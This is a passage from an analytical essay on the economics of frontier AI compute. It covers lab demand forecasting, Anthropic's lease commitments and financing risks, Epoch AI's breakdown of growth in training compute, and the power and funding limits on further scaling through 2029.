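A lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have, so it has to forecast demand. Amodei argues that this forecast determines whether the lab makes money. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects half of it to go to customers, where each dollar of compute brings in three dollars of revenue. The second row below shows his example, and the other rows apply the same ratio.

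| Compute that customers use | Compute left for R&D | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $40 billion | $180 billion | $80 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $33 billion | $67 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |

The lab makes the most money when customers use compute that would otherwise go to research, but it depends on that research for its next model. Patel asked why a lab that believes in fast progress would not put much more than half its compute into research. Amodei cited diminishing returns. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% multiplies research compute by only 1.4. On the corrected loss curve, a training run 1.4 times as large removes about 6% of the remaining excess loss, and the lab gives up $60 billion of revenue to run it.

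Overestimating demand can ruin a company. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He therefore bought less than the company would need if its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Anthropic seems to have needed the expensive short-term compute in the third quarter because of this caution.

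By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to come due before the end of 2030. If growth disappoints, it can pay next year's share from its cash, but it needs several times its present revenue to pay the later bills. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

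Contracts for chips and power also last much longer than the models. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model for four months, whereas Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years and some of its power agreements for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A lab can use the same data centre for many models, so one failed model need not put it out of business. But each new model has to attract enough customers to pay for buildings and power the lab ordered several model generations earlier.

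Other companies carry much of the debt. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun. The owners of the data centres borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. If Anthropic could not pay, the loss would fall on the owners and then on their lenders.

The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that this borrowing adds to risks across the financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it harder to tell who would suffer if revenue fell short. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft illustrates the circularity. Microsoft owns a large stake in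 OpenAI and receives part of its revenue, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's cloud sales therefore depend on the success of a company it partly owns.

Shares in the AI cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October as investors weighed spending on data centres against the revenue it was producing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Companies like these usually pay more to borrow when their shares fall, so a loss of investor confidence could slow construction before any lab missed a payment.

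### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Money is only useful to a lab if it can buy working chips with it. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 in 2023. Epoch AI also measured what drove the growth in the largest runs since 2018:

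| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

Multiplying these factors gives growth of 3.6-fold a year. This is slightly below the direct estimate of 4.2-fold because some models lack data for at least one factor.

Training runs can't keep getting longer. If their length grows 1.53-fold a year, a 90-day run would become one of more than 16 months within four years, and its methods would be out of date by the time it finished. Suppose better methods make compute three times as effective each year, and a lab needs a model by a fixed date. It could start an 18-month run now, or wait a year and start a six-month run on the same chips. The shorter run uses a third of the compute with methods three times as efficient, so the two models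 are equally good, and the lab can use the chips for something else during the year it waits. On these assumptions, the best length is about 11 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, it is less than seven months.

Without longer runs, the other two factors would give only 2.4-fold growth a year. To maintain fourfold growth, a lab would have to increase the number of chips in each run 2.8-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold.

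Individual training runs have probably not kept to the old trend of fourfold growth a year. Continuing that trend from GPT-4 would imply a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Most 2026 Claude models used less than a thirtieth of that, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so there may have been a few much larger undisclosed runs.

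The labs' total compute has stayed closer to the trend. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s to 1.7 million. Outside forecasts for the end of 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts each, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in OpenAI's computing power. The labs appear to have used much of the new capacity for experiments, RL and serving customers rather than larger pretraining runs.

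### The share that is left to buy

The leading labs have been able to increase their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Adding the frontier teams at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, recommendation systems, and image and video generators. These shares are uncertain because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips, and nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold are already running.

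World AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If the two largest labs together have a fifth of it and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Competition for chips is already visible in prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely reason.

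Building faster is difficult. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and some will never be built. A shortage of one part can leave the others idle, so spending more on chips doesn't help a site that is waiting for a transformer.

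The table shows what OpenAI would need if it continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025. It starts from 5.5 gigawatts and $50 billion in 2026 and assumes that each fourfold increase in compute takes three times the power and money.

| Year | Compute (2026 = 1) | Power | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 5.5 gigawatts | $50 billion |
| 2027 | 4 | 17 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2028 | 16 | 50 gigawatts | $450 billion |
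| 2029 | 64 | 149 gigawatts | $1.35 trillion |

OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which falls short of the second row. If the whole 64-fold increase went into larger pretraining runs with unchanged methods, it would remove a little over half of the excess loss.

Running continuously, 149 gigawatts would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres together to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Amodei's rough projection for the industry is higher still, at about 300 gigawatts in 2029, based on his estimate that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure was tripling each year. The two forecasts can't both be right. Unless AI itself brings in enough money to change what governments and utilities build, the agency's is the safer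 guide, because it is based on known policies and limits, while Amodei extended a trend in his head during an interview.

Funding would face similar limits. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Once the labs use most of the supply, quadrupling their compute each year would require roughly tripling this spending, even if chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, the labs' compute will still grow, but more slowly, because even a constant budget adds new and better chips every year.
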